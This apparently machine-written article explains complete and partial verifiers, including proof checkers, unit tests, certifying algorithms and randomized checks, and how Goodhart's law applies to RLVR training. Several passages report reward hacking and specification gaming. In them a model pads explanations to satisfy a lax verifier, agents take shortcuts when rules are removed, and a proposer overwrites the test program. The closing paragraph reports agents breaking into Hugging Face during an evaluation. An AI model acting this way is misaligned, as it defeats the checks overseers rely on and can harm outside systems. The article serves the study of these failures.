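# Complete verifiers such as proof checkers and partial verifiers such as unit tests

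## What it means for a verifier to accept an output

A verifier is a procedure that takes a proposed output, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or an exam answer, and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. The proposer is whatever produces the outputs, which in current AI work is usually a large language model or a search process built around one. This division is useful because checking an output often takes much less computation than finding it. For example, one multiplication confirms that 17 times 23 is 391, but discovering those two factors takes a search. The user does not need to trust or understand the proposer, as long as the verifier's acceptance means what the user thinks it means.

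A pass from one verifier can mean much more than a pass from another. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only when every step follows by fixed rules. A suite of unit tests runs a program on a handful of inputs and accepts it if the results match the expected ones, even if the program would fail on every other input.

Engineers use a verifier's verdict in two ways. The simpler is selection, in which they generate many outputs and keep one that passes, without changing the generator. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) applies this to programs for Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. A code generator produces candidates until one satisfies a written specification.

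The other use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and the result becomes the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Previously, the reward came from a second model trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function, and subtracts a penalty if the model being trained drifts too far from where it started. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual recipe. The model answers the same question several times, and the verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, each passing answer scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, and the update makes answers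 like the passing ones more likely. A wrong acceptance during training therefore teaches the model to produce more bad outputs, whereas one during selection gives the user a single bad output.

### Accepted outputs and good outputs

Among all the outputs that a proposer could submit for a given task, let G be the set that have the intended property and A the set that the verifier accepts. The intended property is whatever the user wants to be true of an output, whether or not it is written down.

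A verifier is complete if A lies inside G, so that every output it accepts has the whole intended property. It is partial if A contains all of G and also some bad outputs. Outputs in A but outside G are accepted errors, and outputs in G but outside A are wrongly rejected. If A and G are the same set, the verifier is complete and makes no mistakes, which happens for simple tasks like the multiplication above.

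When a complete verifier accepts an output, the output is good, but when it rejects one, the output may still be good and merely in a form the verifier could not handle. A partial verifier is conclusive only when it rejects an output, which shows that the output is bad. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same letters and studies a verifier that accepts every correct response, which makes it partial whenever it also accepts errors. The paper points out that the training objective depends only on how often the model's answers fall in A, the set of accepted outputs, so good outputs and accepted errors earn the same reward.

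A complete verifier can be as useless as a partial one. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, note that a validator which rejects everything never accepts a wrong result. It is complete in the sense above, but it is useless. A partial verifier that accepts everything is useless too. In practice, a verifier's value depends on how often it makes the errors its definition allows, which are rejecting correct outputs if it is complete and accepting wrong ones if it is partial.

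For a partial verifier, the chance that an accepted output is correct depends on how often the proposer is right as well as on how many wrong outputs the checks catch. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured several checkers that test only necessary conditions. On TACO, a collection of programming problems, the public tests caught 88% of the wrong programs written by a small language model, Qwen3-4B, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. Correct programs were rare, about one in sixteen working backwards from the two percentages, so the 12% of wrong programs that passed outnumbered the correct ones. On CodeContests, a similar collection, the tests caught 91% of the wrong programs, and 21% of the accepted programs were wrong.

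Many real checkers are neither complete nor partial, because they accept some wrong outputs (false positives) and reject some correct ones (false negatives). Gupta and Joshi report a language model that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. A rule-based checker on the same problems had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. This result doesn't establish that the checker is complete, because A and G range over all possible outputs and a test set is only a sample. The same survey describes an audit of a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger, an error that a sample of problems with small answers would not have revealed.

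Both labels are also relative to a property. A checker that compares final answers with a flawless answer key may be complete for "the final answer is right". Gupta and Joshi observe that if the user also wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes an accepted error. This happens because G shrinks while the checker stays the same.

### The same words in other fields

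Logicians would call the complete verifier defined above *sound*. In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves nothing false and complete if it proves everything true, so "complete" would describe the opposite inclusion, G inside A. The terms have the same meanings in the theory of interactive proofs, where an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier of limited computing power. Completeness requires that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and soundness requires that no prover can convince it of a false one, except with some small probability. A complete verifier's guarantee likewise covers every proposer, however clever, because whether A lies inside G depends only on the verifier.

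In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the terms soundness and completeness to language models. They trained small verifier models against "helpful" provers, rewarded for correct solutions to school mathematics problems that convinced the verifier, and "sneaky" provers, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. They did not expect perfect soundness from a neural network, so they settled for a low false-positive rate against attacks found with limited optimization. This is much weaker than requiring A to lie inside G, since a longer search may still find wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

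In research on verifying neural networks, the verifier judges a network, and the property is typically robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image never change the label. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does, and complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses "complete verifier" for a procedure that always either verifies the property or returns a counterexample. Both definitions of completeness require the verifier to always reach a verdict, whereas a verifier whose A lies inside G can answer "unknown" any number of times, since that is a way of not accepting.

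The vocabularies conflict in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). The paper considers a procedure that searches for an input on which the network misbehaves and reports success if it finds none. Every robust network passes because there is no such input to find, and the paper correctly calls the method complete but not sound. In the terms used above, the method is a partial verifier.

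| Requirement | Term used here | Logic and interactive proofs | Neural-network verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accepted output has the property (A inside G) | complete | sound | sound |
| Every output with the property passes (G inside A) | partial, if some bad outputs pass too | complete | complete, with the added demand that the method never answers "unknown" |

### One sorting function, four checkers

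Suppose a user asks a language model for a function that sorts lists of numbers. A first attempt at stating the intended property is that, for every list, the function returns the same numbers in non-decreasing order.

A simple way to check a sorting function is to run three unit tests, say on the lists [3, 1, 2], [7] and the empty list. Every correct sorting function passes. A function that removes repeated numbers before sorting also passes, because none of the test lists contains a repeat, even though it wrongly turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. So does a function that stores the three expected answers and returns wrong answers for every other list. The tests are therefore a partial verifier, and they would still be partial with three thousand lists.

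Another checker requires a formal proof that the result is in order for every possible list. This covers infinitely many inputs, where the tests covered three. But a function that always returns the empty list passes, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The unit tests would have caught that error. The checker must also establish that the input and output contain the same numbers, repeats included, as explained in the notes to UC Davis' *Lecture 11*, on checking sorting programs. So this checker is complete for "the result is always in order", but for "the function sorts", it accepts some incorrect functions. It also rejects correct sorting functions that are submitted without a proof.

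If the proof must also show that the result is a rearrangement of the input, the checker rejects both the empty-list function and the function that drops repeats, because no such proof exists for either. Every function it accepts sorts every list, so A lies inside G, though the checker still wrongly rejects correct functions that come without proofs. A function that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one also satisfies the specification. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings a second it could need 77 years. If the user also wants the answer the same day, G is smaller, and the checker is not complete for that G.

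The fourth checker, which Namjoshi and Zuck work out in detail, inspects each list the function returns at run time, rather than the function itself. Confirming that the output is in order takes one pass. Confirming that it is a rearrangement of the input is about as hard as sorting if the checker has only the two lists. They therefore have the sorting program also supply a certificate, which lists the input position of each number in the output. For the input [2, 2, 1], the output is [1, 2, 2] and the certificate can be (3, 1, 2), because the 1 came from position 3 and the two 2s came from positions 1 and 2. The checker confirms the order, checks that each output number matches the input number at the given position, and marks that position as used. If a position comes up twice, the checker rejects the output. Without this rule, a program could return [1, 1, 1] with the certificate (3, 3,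 3) and pass. The whole check takes time proportional to the length of the list, and the checker is short enough that Namjoshi and Zuck verified it formally.

This is a complete verifier, but it judges only a single returned list. The function that drops repeats passes on [3, 1, 2], because that result is correct, and fails on [2, 2, 1]. The user learns of the bug only when a list with repeats comes along, which is fine for a spreadsheet but less so for a controller that cannot stop halfway. A correct list also fails if its certificate is wrong. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) know of more than a hundred algorithms that produce certificates like this, and argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. A user can rely on each checked answer even when nobody has proved the program correct.

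The UC Davis lecture describes a check that needs no certificate but has a small chance of error. It builds the polynomial (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) from the input and a matching one from the output, then compares their values at random points from a large set. Lists with the same numbers give the same polynomial. Two lists of equal length with different numbers give polynomials that agree at fewer than N points, so a random point almost certainly exposes the difference. The theory of interactive proofs calls this high-probability guarantee soundness, and it is slightly weaker than requiring A to lie inside G.

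### Three gaps between verdict and intent

The sorting functions that passed did so for different reasons. To distinguish these reasons, we can define S as the set of outputs that satisfy the specification, which is the written, checkable statement that stands in for the intended property. A verifier is complete if everything it accepts satisfies the specification (A lies inside S) and everything that satisfies the specification has the intended property (S lies inside G). Either condition can fail. The checker that actually runs may also accept a different set from the one its designer had in mind.

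The proof about the empty-list function was valid and the checker worked, but the specification required only that the output be in order, which is not all the user meant by sorting. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats the gap between what a user means and what a program does as the central problem of AI-written code, and proposes that AI translate informal requests into formal specifications that a machine can check. That translation can also go wrong. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* expects specifications to require less than the user intended, so that many programs satisfy them. It finds no way to detect the omissions by comparing the specification with the request, because whatever is missing from one is probably missing from the other.

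Dropping repeats passes the unit tests because they check only three lists, even though the user may have specified exactly the right property for all lists. Proofs can have a similar gap when the thing proved correct is a stand-in for the thing that runs. McConnell and colleagues warn that a sound proof for an algorithm is far from a guarantee that an implementation of it is correct. Existing verifiers for neural networks assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. With one standard number format and rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then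 I found a bug*, describes a milder case, in which testing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran and which the proof did not cover.

The remaining gap is between the checker's design and its running code. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted realistic mistakes in small verifiers and compared them with stricter versions on the same generated answers. A mathematics checker that took the first number it found in a response accepted 83% of the wrong ones. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. Because Ray planted the bugs on purpose, the figures show how many wrong answers a small mistake can let through but don't measure how common such mistakes are. Bugs of this kind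 also make verifiers reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted.

All of these definitions assume that A, the set of outputs the verifier accepts, is fixed. Gupta and Joshi list one source of error that breaks this assumption. A proposer with enough access to its surroundings can alter the verifier, for instance by overwriting the program that runs the tests, so that A includes whatever the proposer has produced. A proof that the original checker was complete does not apply to the altered one.

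## Which properties can be checked completely

Since completeness is relative to a property, a critic can object that the distinction between complete and partial verifiers is empty. A program that passes three tests has the property "passes these three tests", and for that property the tests are as complete as any proof checker.

1. Every verifier accepts some set of outputs, A.
2. Belonging to A is itself a property, which each output has or lacks.
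3. Every output that the verifier accepts has this property.
4. So every verifier is complete for something, and calling one complete and another partial only reveals which property the speaker had in mind.

The property that matters depends on how people will use the accepted output, such as by installing a program or citing a theorem, so we can't choose it to suit the verifier. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues describe a bug in the binary search of Java's standard library. The code found the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum. On a very large array, the sum exceeded the largest number that the format could hold, but the bug survived for nearly a decade because no test array was big enough to trigger it. The tests were complete for the property "passes these tests", but programmers were relying on the search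 to work on any array.

Passing the tests is sometimes all the user needs. For example, a function that converts month names to numbers may only receive twelve different inputs, so twelve tests can cover all of them.

When Lean accepts a proof, it establishes that a formal statement follows from certain axioms, but that statement may not capture what the user wanted. A complete verifier therefore needs a specification that implies the intended property. People can read and dispute a specification, whereas Amrollahi and colleagues note that the property a test suite checks is only whatever its designer encoded in examples. One of their own specifications is for a function that should identify derangements (rearrangements of a list in which no item keeps its place). It requires that everything the function accepts be a derangement. As they point out, a function that accepts nothing would satisfy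 this, and a reader can see that from the specification's text. A list of example inputs and outputs fits infinitely many rules, so a reader has to guess which one the designer meant.

### Existence claims and universal claims

Whether a complete verifier is possible depends largely on the logical form of the property. The easiest claims to check are that an object with some feature exists. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule with ten sessions. Verifying it takes 100 checks, one on each session's speakers and room and two for clashes within each of the 45 pairs of sessions. Anyone can run these checks on a proposed schedule, however it was found, and a schedule that passes them all proves that a conflict-free one exists. Many of the mathematical constructions found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which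 language models rewrite programs to raise a score, can be checked in the same way.

This only works if the feature can be checked exactly. "There is a program that sorts every list" also begins with "there is", but someone given the program still has to show that it sorts every list.

A claim about every input is harder to confirm than to refute, because a single counterexample refutes it. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, once had a function meant to recognise equations whose terms all have the same even power. Amrollahi and colleagues show that the old version was wrong with one equation, x⁴ + y² = c, which it incorrectly accepted. Showing that the repaired version is correct requires an argument that covers every equation.

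If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can try them all. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, and testing them all takes a little over four seconds at a billion tests a second. Such a test is a complete verifier, provided that the expected answers are right and the function's result depends only on its input. A 64-bit integer has 2⁶⁴ values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at the same rate would take 585 years. With two 64-bit inputs, the number of combinations is still finite, but exhaustive testing is completely impractical.

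Testing alone cannot prove that a property holds across an infinite domain. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation connected with the prime numbers all lie on one vertical line. People had checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). Such checks could have refuted the hypothesis by finding a solution off the line, but they could not prove it. In November 2026, after mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude, in more than 17 million lines of Lean. The exported proof was a 61.6-gigabyte file. Two independently written checkers accepted it, one in 27 minutes 42 seconds and the other in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

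However, finitely many tests can settle a claim about infinitely many inputs when a theorem covers the untested ones. For example, a polynomial in one variable of degree d, meaning that its highest power is xᵈ, equals zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. So if two formulas are both known to be quadratic and they agree at three different inputs, they agree at all inputs. The tester must already know that both formulas are quadratic, because a program that behaves like a quadratic except when the input is 7,391 could pass the same tests.

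### Random trials with a proven error bound

With several variables, counting the points where a polynomial is zero no longer shows that it is zero everywhere. Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Lecture 9*, gives the example x² − y, which is zero at (1, 1), (2, 4) and infinitely many other points. Testing every point of a suitable grid still works, but Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, notes that a method without randomness could need as many as (d + 1)ⁿ points for degree d and n variables. For degree 10 and 20 variables, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁰ points, which would take about 21,000 years to test at a billion points a second.

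Random points do far better. If a tester picks each variable's value independently and at random from a set of m numbers, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere evaluates to zero with probability at most d/m, regardless of the number of variables. To check whether two polynomials are the same, the tester evaluates their difference. With degree 10 and ten million numbers to choose from, one random point misses a difference with probability at most one in a million, and two independent points both miss it with probability at most one in a trillion.

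Oveis Gharan proves the lemma by adding one variable at a time. Let k be the highest power of the last variable, and let q be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies this power. Since q has degree at most d − k and one fewer variable, the lemma already applies to it, so q evaluates to zero with probability at most (d − k)/m. If q is not zero, a polynomial of degree k in the last variable remains, and at most k of the m values make it zero, which happens with probability at most k/m. The whole polynomial therefore evaluates to zero with probability at most the sum of these bounds, d/m.

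Lipton was one of the discoverers. He and Richard DeMillo published a version with the weaker bound dn/m in 1978, as part of their work on program testing. It gives random testing a guarantee only for programs that are known to compute polynomials of limited degree.

Rūsiņš Freivalds had found a similar check for matrix products a year earlier. A proposer is given two matrices, X and Y, and returns a claimed product Z. The verifier picks a vector r of random zeros and ones, computes X(Yr) and Zr, and accepts if they are equal. Multiplying Y by r first means the verifier never has to compute XY. If Z is correct, the check always passes.

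Suppose X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and Y has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposer returns 51 in place of 50. Multiplying a matrix by a vector of zeros and ones adds up the columns that the ones select. If r is (0, 1), the correct product gives (22, 50) and the proposed one gives (22, 51), which reveals the error. The vector (1, 1) also reveals it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't, because they leave out the second column. The check therefore catches this error half the time.

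Any wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. Suppose Z has a wrong entry in some column, and every entry of r is fixed except the one for that column. Switching that entry between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results, so at most one of the two choices can make them agree. If the entries of r come from m numbers instead of two, the probability is at most 1/m.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, whereas one trial takes at most three million. A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 trials if the check is run 20 times.

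Testing an ordinary program on random inputs is similar but has no such bound. Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The same arithmetic applies to Freivalds' check, but each of its trials is proven to catch any wrong product at least half the time, while the chance that a random test exposes a bug in an arbitrary program is unknown. Someone who inspected a few random entries in a million-entry matrix would almost certainly miss a single wrong one, but that entry affects half of the random sums that Freivalds' check uses.

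The conference schedule falls in between. If it has a conflict, a randomly chosen requirement has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would show for certain whether the schedule has a conflict.

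Freivalds' guarantee holds only if the proposer commits to Z before the verifier draws r, because a proposer that knows r can construct a wrong matrix that passes. For the same reason, the verifier must draw a new vector for each check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns proofs that a language model was run correctly, states the bound for a fixed wrong product over a field, a number system with exact arithmetic. On hardware that rounds, even a correct product can fail an exact comparison, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding also lets small errors pass. *Maverick* (2026), on handing a language model's computations to an untrusted machine, adds that the check saves no work when the task is to multiply a single matrix by a single vector, because checking takes as much computation as the multiplication itself.

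Like the polynomial check on sorted lists, both methods fall slightly short of completeness, but the bound on the chance of accepting a wrong output holds for every wrong output, and the user can make it as small as needed. The more candidates a proposer tries, the smaller the bound has to be. If a proposer submits a billion wrong products and each faces 20 trials, up to about 950 can be expected to pass. With 60 trials each, the expected number is below one billionth.

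### Certificates for single answers

Some properties are hard to check from the output alone but easy to check with a little extra information from the proposer, called a certificate. The position list that accompanied the sorted output in the previous section is an example. Algorithms that produce a certificate with every answer are called certifying algorithms.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. It is easy to check that 18 divides both, but 9 would pass the same test, so the test alone is a partial verifier. The proposer therefore also supplies two integers, 4 and −5, for which 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so it can't be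 larger than 18. Checking this equation as well makes the verifier complete. No such pair of integers exists for 9, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

The certificate for "yes" can look quite different from the one for "no". Suppose an algorithm must decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. It can certify a yes by giving the colouring. For a no, Kurt Mehlhorn's slides *Certifying Algorithms* use a closed loop with an odd number of links, because two colours cannot alternate around it. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a similar pair of certificates for deciding whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. The certificate is either a description of such a drawing or a part of the network that belongs to one of two types known to make such a drawing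 impossible.

SAT solvers have made complete checking practical on a large scale. They look for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If the solver finds one, the checker substitutes the values and evaluates the formula. The answer "unsatisfiable" is a claim about every possible setting, and a formula with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, so the solver provides a proof instead. For example, a formula that requires all four of "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" is unsatisfiable, because the first two together force a to be true and the last two force it to be false. A proof in DRAT, a common format, contains a long series of steps of this sort, and a small separate program checks each one.

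Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, used such certificates to check SAT solvers whose code language-model agents repeatedly rewrote to make them faster. A new version could earn a reward for speed only after an external program had checked its satisfying assignments and DRAT proofs on a set of benchmark formulas. When the researchers removed their written rules for the agents, the agents tried shortcuts, such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable, which often failed the checks. In the researchers' own runs, the best solver evolved with the rules in place solved 347 formulas from the 2025 SAT Competition, while the competition's winner solved 334. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) used the same two checks and discarded any variant that failed either one.

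As with the sorted lists, each certificate shows only that one answer is correct. Neither project proved its solvers correct, so a solver whose answers passed the check on hundreds of formulas may still fail on the next.

The checker must also be correct. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, one of the more complicated programs finds the largest possible set of links in a network such that no two share an endpoint. Its description and code take up 15 pages. Its checker fits on one page, which is short enough to prove correct, but an error in it evidently went unnoticed until Alkassar and colleagues set out to do so. They discovered that the checker never confirmed that the chosen links belonged to the network.

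### Why Rice's theorem does not rule out proof checkers

Certificates also get around a limit on what computers can decide about programs. Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it sorts. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P stops. We would write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input. If P stops, the new program sorts, and if P runs forever, the new program never returns anything. Checking whether the new program sorts would therefore tell us whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

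For such a property, the sets A and G defined earlier cannot be equal if the verifier looks only at programs and always reaches a verdict. Such a verifier must accept some bad programs or reject some good ones. A complete verifier is still possible because it is allowed to reject good programs.

A proof checker avoids the problem by requiring the proposer to submit a proof that the program has the property. The checker only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules, which an algorithm can always do. Even termination, the property Turing studied, can be proved for particular programs. For example, the standard method for computing a greatest common divisor replaces the larger number with a remainder at each step. The remainders are whole numbers that keep shrinking and never fall below zero, so the method must stop. Lean accepts arguments of this form.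 Amrollahi and colleagues sum up the advantage of proofs as "sound acceptance, not complete decision".

However, some correct outputs have no proof. This follows from Turing's result. If a proof system never proved anything false and had a proof, for every program that runs forever, that it does so, one could always find out whether a program stops. One computer would run the program while another went through every possible proof, looking for one that the program runs forever. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof, so there would always be an answer, which Turing showed to be impossible. Any system that never proves anything false therefore fails to prove, for some programs that run forever, that they do. A stronger system proves more of these cases, but never all of them.

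Far more often, a proof exists and nobody has found it. Lean has been able to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for years, but nobody has one to submit. Producing a certificate can also be harder than producing an answer. *LLM2SMT* (2026) reports on a coding agent that wrote an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to formulas about things like numbers and functions. For the one type of formula it covered, the solver handled nearly as many problems as mature solvers. Getting it to write proofs that Lean would accept was the hardest part. This took a lot of human guidance and still failed on some problems. A user who insists on a proof gets nothing from those runs, even if the solver's answer was right. Proofs are even scarcer for ordinary software.

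### Claims about the physical world and human approval

For some properties, no certificate would be enough. Suppose a model designs a bridge, and the user wants it to stand for fifty years. A proof can show that the design stands according to certain equations, given certain loads and materials. We have to measure the steel, the ground and the traffic to check those assumptions, and any finite set of measurements is consistent with the bridge either standing or falling. Measurements can make the claim very likely, but they can't prove it. The same limit applies to some claims about computation. *Seal, Then Sample* describes proofs that can cover every step of a language model's calculation, but notes that they don't prove how much physical computation took place.

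If the property is that a human reviewer clicked "approve", a record of the click is enough to check it completely. But the user usually wants an output that the reviewer would approve after understanding it fully, or one that is actually right, and a click is only evidence of either. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept wrong but convincing answers. Replacing the person with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because such judges tend to favour answers for their length, their position or because the same model wrote them.

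Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often a human reviewer will accept a false claim, whatever the proposer does. Their theorem assumes we know how reliably the reviewer carries out each check. That reliability has to be measured by observing reviewers, who may do worse on new claims than on the ones used to measure them.

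## What Goodhart's law predicts for each kind of verifier

A reviewer who is reliable on ordinary claims may become unreliable when a proposer searches for whatever that reviewer will approve. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is more likely if the measure is occasionally wrong by a very large amount.

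For a verifier, the measure is acceptance and the target is the intended property. The pressure comes from selection or training.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. They had collected about 60 examples by 2020. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A raised bottom face is necessary for a proper stack but not sufficient, so the flipped block was an accepted error. Krakovna and colleagues note that the reward also needed to require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

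In another example, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. A high score was not even a necessary condition for winning, since a boat could win while missing most of the blocks.

Krakovna and colleagues also note that a weak learning algorithm may never find such a loophole, whereas a strong one does. So a specification that worked well enough last year can fail this year even if nobody has changed it.

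### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score is partly noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and both are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true value of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

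In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) calculated how much an imperfect score reduces the gain from generating N candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one. If the score and the true value are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected gain is ρ times what selecting on the true value would give, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain for any N. At that correlation, matching the result of N perfectly scored candidates takes about N⁴ candidates when N is large, but Reddy and Karmakar found that this greatly overstates the number needed when N is small. In this model, the expected true value of the selected candidate keeps rising with N, but more slowly than it would with perfect scoring.

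The noise in a partial verifier's results comes from the wrong outputs it accepts. Selecting outputs that pass also selects some of these, so the pass rate overstates how often the proposer succeeds. A complete verifier errs only by rejecting correct outputs, so every output it accepts is correct.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. Readings from ordinary days would not reveal this error.

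Reddy and Karmakar tested a learned verifier on tasks generated from hidden four-step programs, where each step was one of six operations such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's true score was the fraction of eight input–output pairs it reproduced. The verifier was a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 random programs per task to predict this score from the operations a program contained. With a single candidate, the average true score was 0.079. Selecting by the model's prediction improved the score up to about 512 candidates, but it then fell to 0.104 at 2,048. Selecting by running the programs gave 0.831, though this comparison necessarily favours execution because execution also defined success. In a much larger space of programs, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of falling, so a decline isn't inevitable.

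Unit tests can also become less reliable when the proposer changes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval, a collection of small Python tasks, and checked their programs against a much larger set of tests. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. An error rate measured on one proposer's outputs may therefore be far off for the next proposer's.

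A complete verifier's guarantee holds for every proposer, so a new proposer can't weaken it. The fraction of correct outputs that the verifier rejects can still change, for example because a stronger proposer writes proofs that exceed the checker's memory.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure in a way that does not affect the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher changes students' grades, which does not help them learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, so a model trained to judge quality may learn to reward length. Optimizing against that model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

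A program usually passes its unit tests because its author understood the task, and that understanding also makes the program work on other inputs. A proposer that stores the expected answers passes without understanding the task. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observed a similar shortcut in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a language model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the researchers could work out which features had determined each decision, so they could compute the true score exactly.

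In one experiment, a partial verifier rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision. Every fully correct explanation meets this condition, but so does one that cites almost every feature. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

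A complete verifier accepts an output only if it has the property being checked. Someone who can edit the verdict, like the teacher with the grade book, can still bypass the verifier.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were not expected to capture this variant because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose. Models can now do this. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and the evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

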